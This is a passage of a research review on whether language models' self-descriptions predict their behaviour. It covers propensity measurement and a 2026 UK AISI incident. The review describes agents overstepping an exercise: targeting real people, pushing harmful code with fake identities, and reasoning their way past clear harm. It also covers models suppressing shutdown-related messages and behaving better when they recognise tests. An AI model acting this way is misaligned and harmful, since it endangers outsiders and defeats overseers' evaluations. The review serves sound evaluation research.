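This uniformity may come from the questions more than from shared values. Some actions are better advice than others, and the human participants' average profile also matched the models' at 0.99. If the sensible action in most of these dilemmas reflects the same few values, any competent adviser will produce a similar profile. The models' choices were steadier than their self-descriptions, since rewriting the prompt changed their questionnaire scores by 9.3 percent on average and their choice rates by 2.5 percent.

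### A questionnaire written for language models

Self-descriptions might fail to predict actions in these studies only because the questionnaires cover human qualities that don't apply to language models. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

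Factor analysis of the answers produced five qualities: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (keeping to the request and withholding opinions), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (giving original and confident opinions) and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers). The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every quality, and two halves of the data gave nearly the same factors.

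Contreras observed the models' behaviour by giving them 20 everyday requests, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses for the five qualities, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Quality | Self-description and people's ratings | Self-description and model judges' ratings | People's and model judges' ratings |
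|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' descriptions of themselves barely reflected those differences. Their average correlation with people's ratings has a 95 percent interval of −0.07 to 0.18, which excludes even a moderate correlation.

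Guardedness is the quality closest to the insurer's concern, since a guarded assistant would pass on more questions. It is also the quality people rated most reliably. The interval for the correlation between people's ratings of guardedness and models' self-descriptions has an upper limit of 0.16, which rises only to about 0.21 after correction for measurement error. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

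Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 would be about 0.71 without measurement error, but the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-rated verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. An evaluator who used only model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042) and comes from a single comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

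Only four of the 20 requests targeted each quality, so a broader set might reveal more agreement. More concrete questions would not obviously help. Some of the 300 items described a situation and offered four responses, and their ranking of the models was unrelated to the ranking from the plain statements.

### Traits in the records of agents

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used published records of agents at work instead of inventing situations. They collected 345,667 records from software engineering, research, customer service and other work, and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models. A language model labelled what the agent did at each step, and a word-counting program measured the agent's language. The researchers then subtracted the average effects of the task and the scaffold so that the remaining differences would be due to the model.

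To be kept, a feature had to be stable within a kind of task, fairly consistent across kinds of task, and different between models. Of 318 features, 79 passed, and factor analysis condensed these into six traits. For instance, a "planful" model states what it will do next at almost every step, and a "responsible" one uses words such as "we", "you" and "please".

The models' scores on a questionnaire for the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits, were nearly unrelated to these six traits, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models took the questionnaire, and unrelated measures would average about 0.10 by chance in a sample of that size. Some of the traits are only loosely comparable, since saying "please" is only a small part of agreeableness. But planfulness should resemble conscientiousness, and their correlation was only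 0.12.

The records also show that behaviour on one kind of task can be a poor guide to behaviour on another. Of the 179 features that were stable within a kind of task, 61 failed the check for consistency across tasks, which required an average correlation of only 0.3. If the insurer observes its assistant only on claims, it may learn little about how the assistant handles cancellations.

A trait can correlate with success without causing it. More planful models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.38, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps. But newer models are both more planful and better in many other ways, which could explain the correlation. Telling an assistant to announce its plans might therefore have no effect on its success.

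### The same gap in people

People also fail to act on the values they profess, but their self-descriptions generally predict their behaviour better than models' do. Zhao and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour. Jung and colleagues cite research linking the kind of sexism their test measures to harsher judgements of female job applicants. Such questionnaires therefore predict people's behaviour weakly but in the right direction. For models, the correlations were near zero in two of the studies and sometimes negative in another. Only the comparison of ten values by Huang and colleagues found similar gaps between stated values and actions in people and models.

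People also differ from one another more than the models do, which gives a questionnaire something to detect. The models' choice profiles were almost identical, whereas the correlation between two people's profiles in that study ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of that spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions about choices and gave the same answer to a repeated question 69 percent of the time.

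Even if models' self-descriptions predicted behaviour as well as people's do, they would be a poor basis for deciding how an assistant may treat customers. With a correlation of 0.30, someone who scores above the median on a questionnaire will be above the median in behaviour about 60 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the 0.09 correlation that Contreras found and 50 percent for guessing.

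An employer may rely on a questionnaire because it can't watch an applicant handle a thousand cases before hiring. An insurer can watch an assistant do so in an afternoon. It also has less reason to trust a questionnaire, since the supporting evidence comes from comparing people's answers with their behaviour. The insurer would have to collect that evidence again for models, and once it had recorded enough behaviour to do so, it could judge the assistant directly from those records.

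### Inferring a tendency from choices

The single curve in an ability profile can't represent a tendency, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace it with a product of two. For one model and one item,

chance of success ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band for that item, and a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first factor is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much.

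Their example is a model that has to choose the pot with more money but may prefer red things to blue ones. The red pot holds 100 dollars in both items, while the blue pot holds 101 in the first and 200 in the second. Blue is the right choice both times, but even a slight preference for red leads to a mistake in the first item, while only a strong one does in the second.

Suppose positive values of θ mean a preference for red, a is 4, and the upper limits are 0.5 for the first item and 2 for the second. Liking blue does no harm here, so there is no lower limit and the first factor is 1. A neutral model, with θ at 0, then chooses correctly 88 percent of the time in the first item and almost always in the second. For a model with θ at 1, the figures are 12 and 98 percent. Researchers can also estimate θ from a model's choices. A model that takes a blue pot of 200 dollars but not one of 101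 probably has a θ between 0.5 and 2. With many items, the researchers choose the θ that makes the model's record of successes and failures most likely.

If the upper limit is removed instead, the second factor becomes 1 and leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the ordinary curve for a capability. A capability is thus a special case in which no level is too high.

Some items need both limits. In one, a buyer has to choose the most fuel-efficient of three cars, which is yellow. A strong preference for either red or blue leads to the wrong car, and the band runs from −2 to 2. For very narrow bands, the plain product is too low. With limits of −0.5 and 0.5 and a at 1, it gives even a perfectly neutral model only a 39 percent chance of success. The researchers therefore make the curve steeper for narrow bands and rescale it so that it reaches 1 in the middle and stays close to 0.5 at the limits.

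An item needs two limits, not just a midpoint, because a midpoint of zero can describe both an item that allows any amount of bias and one that allows almost none. For example, an arithmetic sum has no limits, since a taste for red doesn't affect the answer, but a choice between two nearly equal pots may allow almost no bias in either direction.

### Tendencies that the experimenters induced

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote 1,412 questions about four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that mistakes would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 set the limits of each band on a scale from −3 to 3.

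They then induced the tendencies in 12 models with instructions at seven levels, which for risk aversion ranged from an absolute preference for risk to an absolute preference for certainty. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured θ correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. This is a sensible check of the measure, but it also tests how well the models follow instructions. The instruction for strong risk aversion was to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than double the expected value. A model that applied this rule would get a high θ even if it had no inclination of its own to avoid risk.

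Huang and colleagues also found that four models, when told to pick the action that reflected a given value, did so 88.7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers instead told them to act as a person who held the value, accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percent. An instruction to favour a value therefore predicts a model's choices much better than the values it states.

The formula explained much less when models had no instruction. On the risk questions, its fit was between 0.81 and 0.86 for models told to avoid all risk, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means the tendency explains nothing. The fit was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models without instructions. That may be because a model with a mild tendency falls inside most bands, so its few mistakes have other causes.

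The exception was Llama 3.2, which appeared extremely fond of risk (θ = −2.79). When the researchers told it to have no systematic preference, its θ rose to 1.33, on the cautious side. A tendency measured under one set of instructions can reverse under another, even when the new instructions are to be neutral.

### What propensities add to a forecast

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether adding propensities to capabilities improves predictions, using 360 questions that each came with a text. Half of the questions had an answer in their text, and for the rest the model had to reply that there was none. The researchers instructed the models to be hesitant, neutral or overconfident. They trained a predictor on the 18 ratings from ADeLe, then added the limits of the band for answering beyond one's knowledge.

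The extra ratings raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 for hesitant models, from 0.673 to 0.689 for neutral ones and from 0.670 to 0.689 for overconfident ones. Adding ratings for the other three tendencies did not consistently improve the forecasts. Even the best of these forecasts is fairly weak, although the questions closely resemble the insurer's problem of when to answer.

A second test used 12 models and six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none designed to measure propensities. The paper doesn't describe inducing any tendencies in these models. When the predictor had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensity ratings raised the AUROC by 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. On benchmarks it hadn't seen, the gain was 0.019, and forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.007).

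The insurer most needs help with new material, and the gain on unseen benchmarks is probably real but small. In the earlier example, where the riskiest fifth of tickets go to staff, raising the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.769 would catch about three more of every hundred mistakes.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The reported forecasts don't test this directly, because the predictor is never given a model's θ. It uses ratings of the questions and learns from past answers which kinds of question are associated with failure. Its success shows that the ratings contain information about the questions, but it doesn't show that a tendency measured on one benchmark persists on other tasks.

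A direct test would measure θ on one set of questions, rate the bands of a different set, and put both into the formula without further training. The insurer could run such a test on its own tickets. It would estimate the assistant's readiness to answer from a few hundred invented cases, use the formula to forecast which of last month's real tickets the assistant would wrongly answer or wrongly pass on, and then give the assistant those tickets. The forecasts would have to beat a simple rating of how doubtful each ticket is, which requires no measurement of the assistant.

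## From test questions to agents at work

If the insurer gave its assistant real tickets from last month one at a time, each with its facts attached, and the assistant could only reply, it would still be taking a test. At work, the same model runs inside a scaffold, takes tickets from a long queue, and can change bookings and payments as well as describe them.

### What changes when a model acts

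*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a model answering questions with an agent built on the same model, and illustrates the difference in their inputs with a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, a few short paragraphs tell the model that it works at an AI company, that an email announces its retirement tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. The model has to say whether it would. The agent in the same position sees a screen on which colleagues arrange lunch, someone has opened the fire safety policy, and a cheerful email announces an update to a new model. Nobody mentions copying, so the agent would have to work out for itself that the update concerns it and that its file access would let it copy itself.

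The possible actions differ as much as the inputs. A questionnaire usually offers a few options, whereas a scaffold turns the model's text into commands, and an agent with a keyboard and mouse could in principle do anything a remote worker can. The insurer's assistant could answer the customer, pass her question on, ask her for the date, search again, or start a refund. A forecast of whether it will answer or pass the question on is of little use if it does something else.

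An agent's earlier steps also affect its later ones. If a search leaves the wrong year's policy in its memory, every later step starts from that mistake. Longer tasks give more chances for such mistakes. If an agent acts acceptably at 99.9 percent of its steps and its errors are independent, it completes 200 steps without a bad one only 82 percent of the time. When later steps depend on earlier ones, the errors are not independent, since one bad step can affect the next fifty.

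*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures how pressure affects agents' choices in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). It gave agents simulated versions of dangerous tools to test what a model would choose if it had the capability. The pressures included scarce resources and the prospect of more autonomy, and under them models often picked the dangerous tools. Agents working through a ticket queue often face deadlines and repeated failures, which exam items rarely include.

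### Two assumptions behind a questionnaire

Many safety tests briefly describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model is a babysitter who has to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Treating the result as a measure of how safe the model will be in use requires two assumptions. The first, "scaffold-generalization", is that the model's responses to descriptions carry over to what it does in real situations when it works inside a scaffold. The second, "situation-generalization", is that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the others that matter.

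The assumptions can fail separately. An assistant might handle cancellation tickets exactly as it said it would, but handle lost luggage quite differently. Or it might handle every kind of ticket the same way, but in a way unrelated to its exam answers.

A narrower claim requires neither assumption. To test whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, a researcher needs only its answer to the babysitter item. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object only to inferring from that answer how the model will behave in use. They also concede that their case against the first assumption is preliminary and that whether the assumption is true remains an open empirical question.

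A difference between two inputs matters only if the model responds to it, so the argument depends on how sensitive models are to their surroundings. An assistant that always passed doubtful questions to someone else would do so in an exam, in a chat window and in the middle of sixty tickets. The weak correlations between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour are a bad sign, because they appeared even in plain written replies, without a scaffold.

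### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured this sensitivity directly. For *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), they collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated work settings. Each setting gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions it takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. In one, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can hold back one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert about AI as spam. Much of this behaviour was fairly mild.

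The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently. They called six of them strategic, because these change what a goal-seeking agent would gain by misbehaving:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
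- whether its written reasoning is private

The other six were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date of the scenario, and the label used to mark off the reasoning.

For a given model and setting, the chance of unsanctioned behaviour is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

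Here b is the starting level for that model in that setting, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current value. The odds of misbehaviour, P ÷ (1 − P), are e^(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂). Changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, the odds ratio, whatever values the other factors have.

Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 2 percent of cases and a conflict of goals has an odds ratio of 1.5. The conflict raises the rate to about 3 percent, and a second factor with the same ratio raises it to 4.4 percent. If the rate started at 50 percent, the same two factors would raise it to 60 and then 69 percent. The researchers prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 percent, which multiplies the odds by 5.2, is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54 percent, which multiplies them by 1.17.

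They studied changes in the rate instead of the rate itself for two reasons. The first is that a high rate has several possible causes. If a model resists being shut down in a scenario designed to make it resist, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may do anything when the prompt is contrived enough. Removing the threat and checking whether the model resists less often helps distinguish these explanations.

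The rates also depended partly on how the researchers developed the settings. Their first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which the way researchers select a test produces the effect they then measure. An evaluator might write 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model and run each 100 times. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent in every version, with or without the threat, the worst version will still show about 9 percent by luck. When the evaluator removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate falls to about 5 percent, so the threat wrongly appears to have nearly doubled it.

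To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models. A revision that did well by chance could then raise the overall rate without favouring the versions that contained a threat. The odds ratios are therefore more trustworthy than the rates, which are still inflated by design and can't be used to predict behaviour in ordinary use.

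In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, four factors had the largest effects. Two were strategic, a stated goal and a conflict of goals, and each changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. The other two were instructions, one against doing what people would disapprove of and one about acting independently or consulting people. The paper describes an even split between strategic and other factors, with strategic factors explaining between 30 and 70 percent of the changes in behaviour for many models. It calls this split somewhat arbitrary, since choosing different factors would have changed it. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts of goals, though models varied a lot. There was no general trend for strategic factors to matter more as capability rose.

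The effects went in the directions one would expect, so the insurer can expect more unsanctioned actions if it changes its instructions from "ask a colleague when unsure" to "resolve tickets on your own". But the starting level b differs for every pair of model and setting, and the formula can't predict it for a new pair. The formula also has no terms for combinations of factors. If instructions to act independently do little harm on their own but a lot when nobody reviews the replies, the average odds ratios would hide this.

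### A judgement and an action from the same point

In July 2026, a UK AISI exercise accidentally became a much harsher test of whether models' answers carry over to their actions. The institute had set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network to measure their capabilities. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went outside the exercise and targeted real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. People spotted the code and refused it, and the institute found no resulting harm.

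Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Most runs of the same model on the same kind of task therefore included no such actions. If the runs were independent, an evaluator who ran the exercise five times would have about a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

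UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines how far the model's alignment contributed to the incident. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. The experiments are in the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A long-running agent's record becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code and removed wording that wrongly suggested the maintainer was fictional. They then added up to 16 clarifications which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

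They let the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Smolin and Wilder had used a similar branching design for single decisions, but here one branch followed an agent in the middle of a task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16, it attempted or prepared a further harmful action in every one of 25 runs, which puts the true rate at 86 percent or more. A rate this close to the maximum can hide some effect, because a drop from 99.9 to 99 percent changes the odds tenfold and 25 runs would not reveal it. Even so, a forecast based on the model's answers would have been wrong nearly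 every time.

Mythos 5 could state the fact that made its action wrong, but an explicit prohibition was far more effective than the facts at changing its behaviour. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That rate is still alarming for a direct order, but it fits the finding from the study of 12 factors that instructions are among the strongest influences on behaviour.

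Five of the six other models in the comparison also often continued in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap.

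One possible reason the answers and actions diverged is that the question prompted a judgement the models would not otherwise have made. In the runs where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. If a model never raised the harm, it had made no judgement about it and so wasn't acting against one.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a second explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, which they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave invalid arguments that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would allow the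 task to continue. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning led to completed tasks, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training process.

The replay also began when an attack was already under way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on both organisations' analyses, says that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, the replay understates how much the facts would have mattered at the start.

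The remedy depends on the explanation. If the assistant doesn't consider the question, the insurer can have the scaffold prompt it with the question before every step that can't be undone, and block the step if the answer is bad. Motivated reasoning would undermine this check. In 25 runs with all the clarifications in place, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn. It called the maintainer simulated increasingly often as the task went on, so the check would have become less reliable the longer the agent worked.

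### From one situation to others

The replay covers one situation. To find out whether it was unusual, the researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded whether the agent tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Often continued the attack in the replay | Tried to deliver harmful code in the new exercises | Main reason given for stopping |
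|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Left out | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Yes | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | No | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

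In the replay, GPT-5.5 often continued an attack already in progress, but it never reached the delivery stage in 500 runs of the new exercises. The two measures are not identical, since the replay also counted preparation, but the starting point evidently matters a great deal. An evaluator who used only one of the tests would have badly misjudged several of these models. Situation-generalization fails here even though both tests came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of hacking task.

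The extremes did carry over. Mythos 5 was the worst in both tests, and Opus 5.5 attacked in neither.

The last column affects how far we can expect the zeros to hold in other scenarios. When GPT-5.5 stopped, its reasoning was mostly about obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the plan, so its rate could rise if those obstacles were removed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, which is a better reason to expect restraint elsewhere. The 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for text before the exercise ended.

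These results all come from hacking exercises with the usual filters off. They don't provide a rate for any other kind of work, and the insurer's assistant has no reason to attack anyone. But the difference between what a model says it would do in a situation and what it does when it is in one may well carry over to a ticket queue.

### When a model recognises a test

Another possible explanation for Opus 5.5's clean record is that it recognised it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast of its ordinary behaviour based on that test will be too favourable.

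Let w be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If it never misbehaves in those runs, then

rate in the test = (1 − w) × rate when unaware

A model might misbehave in 0.3 percent of test runs, and only in runs it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 29 percent of runs, it misbehaves in 0.42 percent of the others, which is close to the overall rate. If it recognises 95 percent, it misbehaves in 6 percent of the others. Test awareness therefore makes a forecast much less accurate only when it is common.

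Evaluators have measured w in several ways. In 2025, UK AISI tested Claude models in simulated work, including Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. The early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

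In the 100 security exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. That leaves a wide range for w. The 2 percent figure could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The 45 percent figure could be too high, because the question may prompt a suspicion that played no part in the run, just as asking about harm prompts a judgement that the agent never made.

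Later Anthropic models misbehaved much less in these exercises and much more often suspected that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree on the cause. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations could be true, and the exercises can't separate them. That would require comparing runs where a model recognises the test with otherwise identical runs where it doesn't, and there may be few unrecognised runs for the most aware models.

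A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake. This could push the result the other way, because an agent that thinks nobody is real may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may be an overestimate. GPT-5.6 Sol stated this in 24 percent of runs, and the other models did so in less than 10 percent.

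Such runs are still worth keeping, because an agent that misbehaves only when it believes nothing is real is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, which was real work. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has said that it is in one. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

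### Matching the test to the job

A claim about the insurer's ticket queue needs a test of the whole agent, including its instructions, tools and memory, since any of these can alter the result. Even the wording of a summary can matter. In the July incident, some of the scaffold's own summaries described real people as "personas", and each new stretch of work began from that description. If the insurer changes the software that condenses its assistant's memory, earlier test results may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

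The test situations also have to come from the job. Reusing the openings of real conversations achieves this only for the first reply. For an agent, the insurer would also have to simulate the customer database and the later messages, and let the assistant work through a day's queue in order. If the simulation is poor, for example because the database has only five customers, the assistant can again recognise that it is being tested.

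If an assistant completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 such runs, the rate could still be 1 percent, or 20 bad replies among 2,000 tickets. If the assistant recognised nine tenths of those runs as tests, only the other 30 show how it behaves when unaware of being tested, and the limit rises to 10 percent. Repeating 100 situations three times, as the researchers did with Opus 5.5, also provides less information than running 300 different situations.

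Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety is a matter of outcomes, which depend on both what a model does and how its surroundings respond. In July a careful reviewer prevented the damage, but the agent would have acted the same way without one. If the insurer's assistant makes a wrong promise of cover in 2 percent of tickets and staff catch half of them, customers receive a wrong promise in 1 percent. An evaluator who measures only the 1 percent won't expect it to rise when staff are busy and catch fewer mistakes.

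The most informative test may be to have the assistant handle real tickets with its real tools for the first month, while staff approve every reply before it goes out. The tickets are a fair sample of the work, there is nothing fake for the assistant to detect, and the insurer can compare the assistant's drafts with what the earlier tests predicted. The assistant might behave better because it knows that people are checking. *Propensity Inference* varied 12 factors, including human review, which was not among the four with the largest effects. The insurer could still check for this effect on its own tickets by hiding the approval step from the assistant.
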